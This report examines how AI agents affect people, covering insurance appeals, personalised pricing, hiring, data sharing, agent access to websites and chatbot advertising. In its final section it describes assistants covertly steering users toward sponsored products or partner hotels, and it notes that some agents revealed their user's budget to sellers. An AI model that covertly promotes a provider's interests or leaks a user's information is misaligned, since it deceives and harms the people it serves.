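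More appeals don't necessarily make an insurer more careful. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 300 claims of $500 each, and AI raises the share of those customers who appeal from 12 to 60 per cent. If all 180 appeals succeed and each costs $100 to process, the insurer pays $108,000 in total. Checking every refusal in advance and paying all 300 claims would cost $180,000, so refusing carelessly is still cheaper. A penalty of $400 for each overturned refusal would make the two options cost the same. At the old appeal rate, the penalty would have to be about $4,400. Penalties and easier appeals therefore work much better together than either does alone.

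### Rights to an explanation and a human decision

European law gives people the broadest rights against automated decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person generally has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

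The word "solely" could let a company escape these duties by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. That case began when a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of her credit assessment, and few people would take such a small dispute to the EU's highest court.

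The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses the AI. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based on the output of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, public benefits and health insurance. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final choice. This right was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for such high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest.

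The United States has no general equivalent, but some states have rules for particular industries. In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers can use AI in the process, but it must take the patient's own medical history into account. The law is of little use to the patients suing UnitedHealth or to those in WISeR, because Medicare is a federal programme and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

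The value of a right to a human decision also depends on how much time the human spends on it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures. At the reported rate, a doctor could sign 3,000 refusals an hour, so requiring a doctor's signature would barely slow the process.

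## Can sellers with AI charge people without it more?

A seller that can estimate how much each customer is willing to pay can charge some more than others for the same product, and software makes such estimates cheap. Two detailed studies predict that personalised prices raise a seller's profit by 8 to 19 per cent and leave customers as a group worse off, even though most of them gain. Nobody seems to have measured how much more people without AI pay, but they are likely targets because a seller can safely charge more to a customer who doesn't compare prices.

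### Five buyers and one seller

Suppose five people value a product at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and it costs nothing to make. If the seller has to charge everyone the same, the most profitable price is $6. Three people buy, which brings in $18. A price of $8 or $4 would bring in $16, and a price of $10 or $2 would bring in $10. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Here it is $6, because the first buyer saves $4 and the second saves $2. The other two people go without, although they would have paid more than the product cost to make.

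Now suppose the seller knows what each person would pay and charges exactly that. All five people buy, and the seller gets $30. More people have the product, but the seller takes the whole gain, including the $6 that buyers used to keep.

Real sellers have less information than this. They can sort customers into groups, and the result depends on the groups.

| What the seller can do | Prices | People who buy | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
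|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge one price | $6 | 3 | $18 | $6 |
| Offer a discount to students, who are the last two buyers | $6 and $2 | 5 | $22 | $8 |
| Sort buyers into three groups | $8, $4 and $2 | 5 | $26 | $4 |
| Price each buyer perfectly | $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 | 5 | $30 | $0 |

The student discount makes nobody worse off. The seller would earn the same from a student price of $4, but only one student would buy. With three groups, three of the five buyers pay less than $6 and two pay $8. Buyers as a group keep less than they did under a single price. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) uses a similar example with six buyers to show that giving a seller more data can help or hurt customers.

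Competition limits what sellers can charge, as it does in bargaining, but only for buyers who look elsewhere. Suppose two people both value a product at $10, and another shop sells it for $5. A seller that can tell which of them has an AI agent checking other shops could charge that person $5 and the other $10. According to the *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), a draft by the US consumer protection agency, personal data may allow businesses to estimate how likely someone is to compare prices.

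### Random prices, demand and personal data

Two people can see different prices for several reasons, only some of which involve personal data. In December 2025, the non-profits Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative reported on an experiment testing prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Hundreds of volunteers put the same products from the same shops in their baskets at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23 per cent above the lowest. Instacart said it varied the prices at random to test them and did not use personal data. It ended the tests later that month.

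Random prices are unfair to whoever gets the high one, but people without AI are no more likely to get it than anyone else. Sellers can learn from random prices how customers respond to different amounts, which is the first step towards personalising prices.

Dynamic prices change with supply and demand. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), retail analyst Neil Saunders explains that everyone gets the same dynamic price at a given moment, while personalised prices differ from person to person. Dynamic pricing can benefit customers when supply is limited. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, cites economist Juan Camilo Castillo's 2024 study of Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high. Compared with flat fares, surge pricing gave riders a benefit equal to about 3.6 per cent of gross revenue, largely because they avoided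 very long waits. Uber and its drivers earned slightly less.

A fare is dynamic if it rises for everyone in a street when a concert ends, and personalised if it rises for one person because their phone is about to die. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that New York's City Council cites a whistleblower who alleged that a major ride-hailing company charged people more when their phones were about to die.

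Some cases of pricing by location are better documented. The price of a 55-inch television in Target's app switched between $499 and $599 as a shopper moved between the store and its car park, according to an investigation that Kim (2026) describes in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by Californian prosecutors over prices that depended on location. In 2025 a San Francisco news outlet found lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms when it set its browser's location to Phoenix or the Midwest instead of San Francisco.

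### How much personalisation earns

Dubé and Misra ran their experiments with ZipRecruiter, a website where companies advertise jobs. It charged small employers $99 a month. In August and September 2015, 7,867 new business customers each saw one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. At $99, 24 per cent subscribed, and at $399, 11 per cent did, so ZipRecruiter lost only about half of its buyers when it quadrupled the price.

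Every customer had answered questions about the company and the job before seeing a price. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of the answers into 133 variables and used machine learning to estimate how each variable affected a customer's interest in buying and sensitivity to price. They could then calculate which price would bring in the most money on average from each customer, allowing for the chance that the customer wouldn't buy.

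| Pricing | Monthly price | Expected revenue per potential customer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $99 | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 |
| Personalised, with a cap | $126 to $499 | $42.21 |
| Personalised, without a cap | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 |

At ZipRecruiter, personalised prices without a cap earned 19 per cent more than the best single price. Managers said they were unlikely to charge anyone more than $499, and with that cap the gain was 8 per cent. A second experiment with new customers confirmed that personalised prices raised profits.

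Total consumer surplus fell, but over 60 per cent of customers would have paid less than $327. These were often smaller companies, typically with about 10 employees, while those that would have paid more typically had about 20. Someone who cares about equality could reasonably prefer this outcome.

Comparing the personalised prices with $327 makes them look better for customers than they might have seemed to those customers. Every personalised price was above the $99 that customers had been paying. ZipRecruiter responded to the first experiment by raising its price to $249 for everyone. The median personalised price was $277, so at least half of the customers would have paid more under personalised pricing than they did at $249. The company stood to gain much more from learning that $99 was too low (55 per cent) than from personalising prices.

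ZipRecruiter also did not need particularly advanced AI for this. It used a standard method and only information that customers had knowingly provided. A seller with browsing histories, purchase records and a language model to interpret customers' messages might do better, but the study does not show by how much.

Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* found a similar pattern in ride-hailing. It estimates that personalised fares would raise the platform's profit by about 8 per cent and drivers' profit by 13 per cent. Riders' total surplus would fall by 2 to 3 per cent, although 62.5 per cent of riders would be better off. Riders willing to pay more for a shorter wait would be worse off. It attributes most of the harm to the platform's market power rather than to its use of data. If the platform used only riders' preferences about waiting, their total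 surplus wouldn't change.

These studies don't show that personalised prices usually favour poorer people. How much someone will pay depends on their alternatives as well as their income. The FTC's draft gives the examples of a delivery company that charges more to people less able to leave their homes, and a ride-hailing company that charges more to users without a rival's app on their phone. A poor disabled person without a car could still get the highest price.

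### How common it is

In 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that help businesses set prices, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey, to explain their products. In January 2025 the agency's staff published initial findings based on documents from some of them. The companies' tools could use a person's location, demographics, browsing history and mouse movements to target prices or promotions, and the companies had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops.

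The staff illustrated the practice with hypothetical examples and did not measure how many of those clients charged individuals different prices, or how much more anyone paid. The FTC's 2026 draft still describes the extent of personalised pricing as poorly understood and its effects on consumers as unclear. Saunders doubts that personalised pricing is widespread among mainstream retailers, but says it is appearing more often because AI makes it easy. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to answer detailed questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

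### What a shopper's agent could do

An AI agent could help a shopper by comparing sellers, hiding the shopper's identity, waiting for a better price, or bargaining. Only bargaining depends mainly on out-negotiating another agent. There is little evidence yet on how well shopping agents do against sellers that personalise their prices, but it is fairly clear why each tactic could work.

Comparing prices is the simplest way for an AI agent to protect a shopper from overcharging. If the agent checks twenty shops, including delivery charges, a seller can't charge that shopper $10 when a rival charges $5. The agent has to compare offers diligently, though, and those in Magentic Marketplace tended to take the first one. It also has to work for the shopper rather than for sellers who pay to have their products recommended.

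Shoppers can wait for a lower price on anything they don't need soon. A person who wants a washing machine some time this year could have an agent check the price every day and buy when it drops below $400. This also hides any urgency from the seller, who could otherwise charge more because of it. Waiting won't help someone whose washing machine has just broken.

Staying anonymous helps some buyers and hurts others. In the example with five buyers, suppose the seller can price anyone it recognises perfectly and charges everyone else $6. The buyers who value the product at $10 and $8 save money by staying anonymous, while those who value it at $4 and $2 want to be recognised because $6 is too much for them. The middle buyer pays $6 either way, and might log in for a small reward. The seller can then infer that anyone still anonymous would pay at least $8, and raise the anonymous price to $8.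 The $8 buyer now has no reason to hide, and once this buyer logs in too, the $10 buyer pays the full $10. Hiding therefore protects people best when many others also hide, including those who have nothing to hide. A browser that makes everyone anonymous by default could protect shoppers better than an expensive agent that hides only its owner.

### How sellers could respond

Sellers can make prices harder to compare by adding charges late in the checkout, showing prices only to people who log in, or selling slightly different versions of a product in each shop. A good AI agent can still compare prices in some of these cases, but if it has to open an account to see a price, its user loses their anonymity.

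Sellers can also detect AI agents and block them. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent was disguised as an ordinary web browser. A seller may have legitimate reasons to refuse automated visitors, such as security and the cost of serving them. But a shop that admits only people, or only its own assistant, also makes it harder for customers to check its prices.

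Sellers could also base their prices on what a customer's use of an agent reveals. A customer with a comparison agent will probably leave if the price is too high, so the seller has reason to offer them a low price, while a customer without one may be charged more. But someone who uses an agent that costs $200 a month is probably rich, and an agent that has asked about the same flight thirty times reveals that its user really wants to go. Zhu and colleagues found that some older agents disclosed their user's budget when sellers asked. So an agent doesn't guarantee a lower price, and a badly designed one could raise it.

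### What the law requires

New York City's council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November 2026 to ban surveillance pricing, the critics' name for personalised pricing. The bill covers any price set by an algorithm that uses personal data to offer customers different prices for the same product, according to EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. It applies online and in shops, and the city could fine a business up to $1,000 for each violation. A seller who makes an extra $4 on each sale this way would lose money if the city imposed the maximum fine on more than one in 250 of those sales.

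Mayor Zohran Mamdani had not yet signed the bill on 17 November. He supports it, and under the city's charter it becomes law after 30 days if he neither signs nor vetoes it. Seattle adopted the first such city ban in October. *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026) describes action by several states.

| State | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
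| New York | Businesses must disclose prices that an algorithm sets using personal data | In force since November 2025 |
| New York | Ban online and in shops, with some exceptions | Passed in June 2026, unsigned by the governor in mid-November |
| Maryland | Food retailers and delivery services may not use personal data to charge more for food | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Ban for retailers and delivery services; other businesses must disclose the practice | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
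| New Jersey | Ban for groceries; customers can sue | Takes effect on 1 August 2027 |

There is no federal ban on personalised pricing, and the FTC acknowledges in its draft statement of 19 August 2026 that Congress has not given it power to prohibit the practice outright. It plans to act against sellers who hide personalised pricing from customers who would reasonably expect the same price as everyone else. Under the draft, a seller should disclose that a price is personal, what it is based on and which types of data were used. Telling a customer that a price is "specially selected" would probably not be enough. The public had until 25 September to comment, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The draft creates no new legal duties, so the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a seller broke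 an existing law.

Disclosing personalised prices probably helps people with an AI agent most. The draft suggests that customers who know a price is personalised can use private browsing, choose another shop or decide not to buy. An agent could read the notice on each of forty groceries and check the alternatives in seconds. Someone without an agent, shopping on a phone while holding a child, is unlikely to do so. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), the think tank Center for American Progress argues for limits on how businesses may use customers' data, which would protect both kinds of shopper.

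### Discounts and the case against bans

A complete ban would also prevent some people from getting a lower price. In the example, the seller would go from perfect personalisation back to a single price of $6, and the two buyers who value the product least would go without it. CCIA argues that sellers with imperfect data tend to price below their best guess for fear of losing a sale, so personalised pricing works much like a discount for people who are careful with money, who often have lower incomes. Uber objected to New York's bill because restaurants on Uber Eats can offer discounts based on people's searches and past orders. It said that losing these discounts would hurt small restaurants that can't afford much marketing.

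Council Speaker Julie Menin replied that the bill wouldn't affect discounts. It exempts genuine and transparent ones, such as loyalty programmes and reductions for students and veterans. In the example, a rule that allowed only the student discount would be the best of the four options for buyers, who would keep $8.

The exemption is also the hardest part to enforce, because a discount for one person has the same effect as a surcharge for everyone else. A seller could set the official price at $10 and send the other four buyers personal coupons worth $2, $4, $6 and $8. Everyone would then pay what they would have paid under perfect personalisation. Officials would have to decide whether those coupons were genuine discounts, and each buyer would see only their own coupon.

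Milder rules can also have unintended effects. Dubé and Misra simulated limits on the types of data a seller could use. Every personalised scheme left customers with less surplus than the best single price, and some of the limits left customers worse off than personalisation with all the data did. More than 50 bills are pending in 26 states, and Lent and colleagues, who advise businesses, think many of them may be too broad.

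These laws also depend on someone noticing that prices differ. New Jersey's customers will be able to sue, but first they have to find out that somebody else paid less. The Instacart tests became public because hundreds of volunteers shopped at the same time and compared prices. Shopping agents could make the same comparison every day if their users agreed to share the prices they are offered, and the evidence could help people who have no agent.

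## What happens to people who do not use agents?

People who don't use agents can lose out when others start using them, even if their own circumstances haven't changed. Employers overlook their applications among hundreds of others, and insurers may wonder why they keep their data private. In time, the service counter or phone line they relied on may close. The best evidence comes from a freelance job market and from public services that went online before there were agents. This evidence is more useful for understanding how people lose out than for predicting how much they will lose because of agents.

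Some people have access to AI agents but choose not to use them. Some object to AI on principle, some don't want to give a company their bank login, and others have always phoned and see no reason to change. Disability can make agents harder to use or more necessary. A person with a memory impairment may be unable to check what an agent has done, while someone who can't use a mouse may need one more than most people do.

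### Lost among the applications

If 100 people each apply by hand for five of 20 vacancies, each vacancy gets 25 applications on average. If each employer then picks one applicant at random, each person gets 0.2 job offers on average. If half of the applicants get agents that apply for all 20 vacancies, the average rises to 62.5 applications per vacancy. Someone who still applies for five then gets 0.08 offers on average, while an agent user gets 0.32. If everyone gets an agent, each person again gets 0.2 offers on average, but employers have 100 applications to read for each vacancy.

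Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for one-off digital jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. The average job got 29 applications before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 63 afterwards. An application's chance of winning fell to 45 per cent of its earlier level. Employers seem to have considered only about 12 applications per job before the release and 17 after it, leaving many more unread.

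AI probably explains only part of this. The average freelancer sent 23 per cent more applications, but the number of freelancers per job rose by 76 per cent, and many of the newcomers might have joined without AI. Only 14 per cent of the later applications used the website's own AI writing tool, though the researchers couldn't tell who used ChatGPT.

Crowding is worse when places go to whoever asks first, because software can send requests at any hour. In Britain, resellers have used fairly simple programs to book driving tests in bulk, then sold them to learners for several times the official fee of £62. A learner who looks for a slot after work may find none, however often they try.

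### When a good letter stops helping

Employers on Freelancer.com used to learn something from applicants' cover letters. Galdin and Silbert measured how well each letter fitted the job by having a language model grade it on nine criteria, such as whether the freelancer had understood the task. Scores ran from 0 to 18, with extra weight on tailoring and a penalty for copying from the same person's other letters.

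Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued tailoring enough that a letter scoring one standard deviation higher on it raised the freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $25.67 less. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was equivalent to a bid reduction of only $14.85.

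Letters written with the website's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. Among AI-written letters, those that took longer scored lower. A high score no longer predicted a five-star result. The time a freelancer spent on the application still predicted one, but employers can't see how long it took.

Freelancers who write their own cover letters are affected too, because employers can't tell that they did. A careful writer's advantage has fallen by about $11 per job, or a tenth of the average winning bid. Weak writers have less to lose, and may do better now that the letter matters less.

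Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters revealed nothing about applicants. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, while employers were about as well off as before because lower pay made up for worse hires. The simulation is more extreme than what happened, since real letters kept more than half of their value.

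Employers might respond by relying on track records. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model applicants who differ in how easily they can polish their materials. They prove that, in the limit as these differences grow, the best rule for society is to ignore the materials and select on credentials and work history. The proof assumes that among people with the same record, skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job, which is plausible for surgeons but less so for copywriters.

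Newcomers would suffer most from such a rule, whether or not they use AI. It may also work badly for employers on Freelancer.com, where Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3 per cent of differences in ability. Qian and Yu suggest hiring people with strong records directly and letting some of the others qualify through a demanding written application. They also point out that requiring a letter can simply waste applicants' time when the letter no longer affects who gets the job. Dropping the requirement would help people who write their own letters more than people who can generate one in seconds.

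Not all AI help makes applications less informative. Qian and Yu cite an experiment in which software that corrected résumés but did not write them increased hiring, because employers could understand the résumés better.

Employers could also let applicants' agents argue for them. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared ordinary screening by a language model with a procedure in which agents for the employer and the candidate exchanged evidence. On 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs, the exchange raised the share that advanced from 33.3 to 39.3 per cent with GPT-5.5 and from 34.0 to 35.5 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7, although some applications that passed ordinary screening failed the new procedure. The experiment didn't make candidates with agents compete against candidates without them. But if an employer has a fixed number of interviews, each one that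 an agent wins for its user leaves fewer for other applicants.

### When silence looks like bad news

Agents can also make it easy for people to prove things about themselves. A driver's agent could send an insurer a verified record of every journey, and a tenant's could send a landlord five years of rent payments. The law professor Peppet argued in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011) that such sharing stops being voluntary. People with clean medical records and good credit scores reveal them to get better terms. Others then have to reveal theirs too, because people assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

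Suppose a car insurer has five equally large groups of drivers, whose claims cost it $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 per driver each year. It charges drivers who share their data exactly what they cost, and it charges everyone else the average cost of those who don't share.

| Who is still silent | Price for silent drivers | Who shares next |
|---|---|---|
| All five groups | $600 | The $200 and $400 drivers |
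| The $600, $800 and $1,000 drivers | $800 | The $600 drivers |
| The $800 and $1,000 drivers | $900 | The $800 drivers |
| The $1,000 drivers | $1,000 | Nobody |

A very safe driver who keeps her driving data private on principle now pays $1,000, instead of the $200 she would pay if she shared it. She paid $600 before anyone could share driving data, so she is $400 worse off even though she has done nothing differently.

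She would lose less if many other drivers also stayed silent, just as shoppers who hide from personalised prices lose less when many others hide. If half of the drivers in every group stayed silent on principle, the price charged to silent drivers would settle at about $686.

In practice, the process often stops early. Sharing may take time or money, and the insurer may not know whether a silent person has any data to share. People also tend to be too trusting of silence. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, the economists Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that players were not suspicious enough when others withheld information. Agents could weaken all three obstacles. Sharing through an agent takes almost no time or money, and once nearly everybody has one, a claim to have no data is hard to believe. An insurer's software may also count silence against people more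 than a human would, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### Services that stop expecting people

An office that deals mostly with AI agents has less reason to keep serving people in person. The closest precedent is services that went online by default. In 2018, a survey by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions found that only 54 per cent of people claiming Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could register their claim online without help.

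Between 2007 and 2009, Indiana replaced many of its local welfare caseworkers with a website and call centres. Counties switched at different times, which let the economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer estimate the effect in a 2023 study. A year after a county switched, enrolment was 15 per cent lower in food assistance, 24 per cent lower in cash welfare and 4 per cent lower in Medicaid. Medicaid enrolment stayed down even after the state abandoned the system.

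Closing offices has a similar effect. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found in 2019 that when the US Social Security Administration closed field offices, the number of disability benefit recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16 per cent. Crowding at neighbouring offices seems to have contributed more to the fall than the longer journey.

When services moved online, these people had to fill in a form instead of talking to a caseworker. A good agent could have filled in that form for them, so the move to agents may do less harm overall than the move online did. But fewer people would still want a human, and a small group has more trouble persuading an agency to keep an office open.

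### Who may bring an agent?

Someone who gives in and gets an agent may find that websites restrict its use. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its website, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In its lawsuit against Perplexity, Amazon alleges that the assistant in the Comet browser broke both rules. In a letter sent shortly before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) argued that hidden agents put customers' private data at risk. The trade publication PPC Land notes that Perplexity's agent doesn't show its user sponsored products, so Amazon also has advertising income to protect.

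In March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon, holding that a customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under anti-hacking law, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for using the site. Because those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, the court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

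The ruling is a preliminary decision about two anti-hacking laws and does not give customers a right to bring an agent. It might have gone the other way for an agent that runs on the AI company's own servers. The court also left open whether Amazon could sue over its terms of service. Amazon is now trying that with an amended complaint based on contract law, filed on 21 September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before, it had begun to block Meta's agent, Muse. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

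Pattison and colleagues want a strong presumption that anyone entitled to use a service may use it through an agent. Agents would have to identify themselves, and platforms could restrict them only to prevent a concrete harm, and then only by the least restrictive means available. This would matter a great deal to disabled people who can't shop online any other way.

People without agents also stand to benefit from the identification rule. A clinic must be able to recognise agents to reserve half of its appointments for people who book by hand. But a shop can use the same identification to shut agents out, which is presumably why some agents conceal what they are.

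### Shorter queues for everyone else

Agents could also make life easier for people who don't use them. If most callers let an agent deal with the tax office online, the rest should spend less time on the phone. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from joining it to being finished is 1/(c − a) hours, where c is the number of callers the office can serve in an hour and a is the number who call in an hour. If the office can serve ten callers an hour and nine call, the average is an hour. If a third of them switch to agents, six are left and the average falls to 15 minutes.

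This depends on the office keeping its staff. If it also cuts capacity by a third, the time rises to 90 minutes, half an hour more than at the start, because a smaller office copes less well when several people call at once. Agents that can make phone calls might also fill the line. No published measurements seem to show which effect is larger.

Shoppers without an agent can also benefit from other people's agents. If a shop has to charge everyone the same price, and many customers' agents compare that price with those of twenty other shops, the shop has to keep it low for everyone. Sharp and colleagues add that public agencies could run their own agents to fill in forms and look for benefits people haven't claimed. Someone who would never set up an agent could then get the money without applying.

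### Keeping a human channel

A few laws already require organisations to keep a human or non-digital option. A Spanish law passed in December 2025 gives customers of large companies and of basic services such as energy the right to speak to a person, and sets a target of answering 95 per cent of calls within three minutes on average. Under an EU directive that took effect in June 2026, people who buy financial services online can ask for a human before they sign if the seller uses a chatbot or a similar tool. A law the Brussels region adopted in 2024 requires public offices to remain available in person, by phone and by post. New Jersey and New York City require most shops to accept cash.

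The Spanish time limit is important because, without one, a company can comply with a right to speak to a human and still leave callers on hold for an hour. A rule would also have to stop companies from charging callers heavily for the phone line. But if prices are the same for everyone, agent users will pay part of the cost of a service they don't use.

Limits on volume work better against crowding than a phone line, which doesn't help an applicant whose letter nobody reads. In the example with 20 vacancies, a cap of five applications per person would return everyone to 0.2 offers and save employers most of the reading. The British government announced in November 2025 that only learners would be able to book their driving tests. This rule keeps out resellers but also a learner's own honest agent.

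Consent rules don't prevent unravelling, since every driver in the insurance example who shares data agrees to it. A ban on using the data, even when customers offer it, would work. American law, for example, bans health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums. A similar ban on using driving data would bring everyone's price back to $600. The driver who values her privacy would save $400 a year, and a safe driver who was happy to share would pay $400 more.

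## Whose interests does a free assistant serve?

Even people who use AI may not have an assistant that serves their interests if the company behind it earns money by steering them. ChatGPT carries advertising on its free and cheapest plans, though OpenAI says that ads don't affect the answers. In one experiment, researchers told chatbots to promote certain books, and 61 per cent of the people who used them chose one of those books, compared with 22 per cent of people who used a search page. Most of the chatbot users didn't notice the promotion. No large AI company has disclosed that it sells this kind of influence over answers, but a free user would have little chance of finding out if one were selling it.

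### How an obedient assistant can favour its provider

Suppose a traveller asks a free assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon for under $150 a night, and the assistant's provider earns a commission from some hotels. The provider could limit the assistant's search to hotels that pay commission. It could make its own booking service the default, so that checking for a lower price elsewhere takes extra effort. It could put a sponsored hotel next to the answer or inside it. If the traveller mentions an anniversary, it could use that to sell advertising for jewellery. It could have the assistant end each answer by offering to plan something else, because every further reply is another chance to show an ad. In each case, the assistant may still find the traveller a quiet hotel for under $150, as they asked.

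*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) sorts commercial influence into four kinds, each harder to detect than the last. An assistant can mention a product, describe a whole category of products favourably, send its user towards a particular shop or action, or slowly change what the user wants over many conversations. Companies and researchers have mostly worked on product mentions, and much less is known about the other three.

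Whether an assistant that favours paying hotels is intent-aligned depends on whose intent counts. The provider is usually a principal too, and its instructions often take priority over the user's. If the provider tells the assistant to put partner hotels first, an assistant that complies is doing what one of its principals wants. Intent alignment would stop the assistant from recommending a hotel because of hidden text on the hotel's website, since neither the provider nor the traveller wants that, but it doesn't protect the traveller from the provider. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, conclude that alignment methods designed for a single principal can fail when a model serves several parties who want different things.

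A provider can set limits on this. Anthropic's constitution lets companies that build on Claude restrict what it does for users, but not turn it against users' basic interests. Deciding whether a slightly more expensive hotel crosses that line takes judgment. Even a model that served only the traveller's interests couldn't help much if the hotel search returned only partner hotels, because it could only choose the best of those.

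### Advertising in today's assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualized ad revenue rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The marketing company Evertune found ads in about 13 per cent of more than 400,000 ChatGPT responses (Robinson, 2026, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*).

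Only adults on the Free and Go plans see these ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company promises to label them, keep them visually separate from the answer, and base the answer only on what is most helpful to the user. It chooses ads using the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads, though users can turn personalisation off. Advertisers get totals such as views and clicks but can't read the conversations. In 31 European markets, OpenAI initially bases ads on the current conversation and needs users' consent to personalise them further (O'Sullivan, *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising*, 2026).

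A separate system picks the ads. It turns the conversation into search queries to find possible matches, and a language model that reads the chat also selects candidates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Advertisers then compete in an auction that gives weight to relevance. An auction of this kind typically multiplies each bid by a relevance score, so a $3 bid with a score of 0.9 (2.7 points) beats a $4 bid with a score of 0.5 (2 points). An advertiser can still beat a more relevant rival, but it has to pay more to do so.

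OpenAI has changed its mind about ads before. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). In February 2026 the company kept ads away from conversations about health. By August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). But OpenAI says the independence of its answers will never change.

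Other companies have made different choices. The table is based on company documents that Qiu and Mei collected in May 2026.

| Product | How it makes money from advertising or shopping |
|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results | Ads above, below and, in some countries, within the summary |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a sentence linking them to the conversation |
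| Meta AI | Meta may use conversations to choose ads and posts on its other services |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products in the app; sellers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads, and no influence by advertisers on answers |

In January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). But an answer without ads can still serve advertisers. For example, someone who asks Meta AI about back pain might see no ads in the chat and then find ads for mattresses on Instagram.

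Amazon has a more direct conflict of interest, because it runs the shop, sells its own products there and charges other sellers for advertising. It told advertisers in 2024 that their ads could appear in its shopping assistant, Rufus, and that Rufus might write text to accompany them. This makes advice harder to distinguish from advertising in Rufus than in ChatGPT.

### What happens when a chatbot is told to sell

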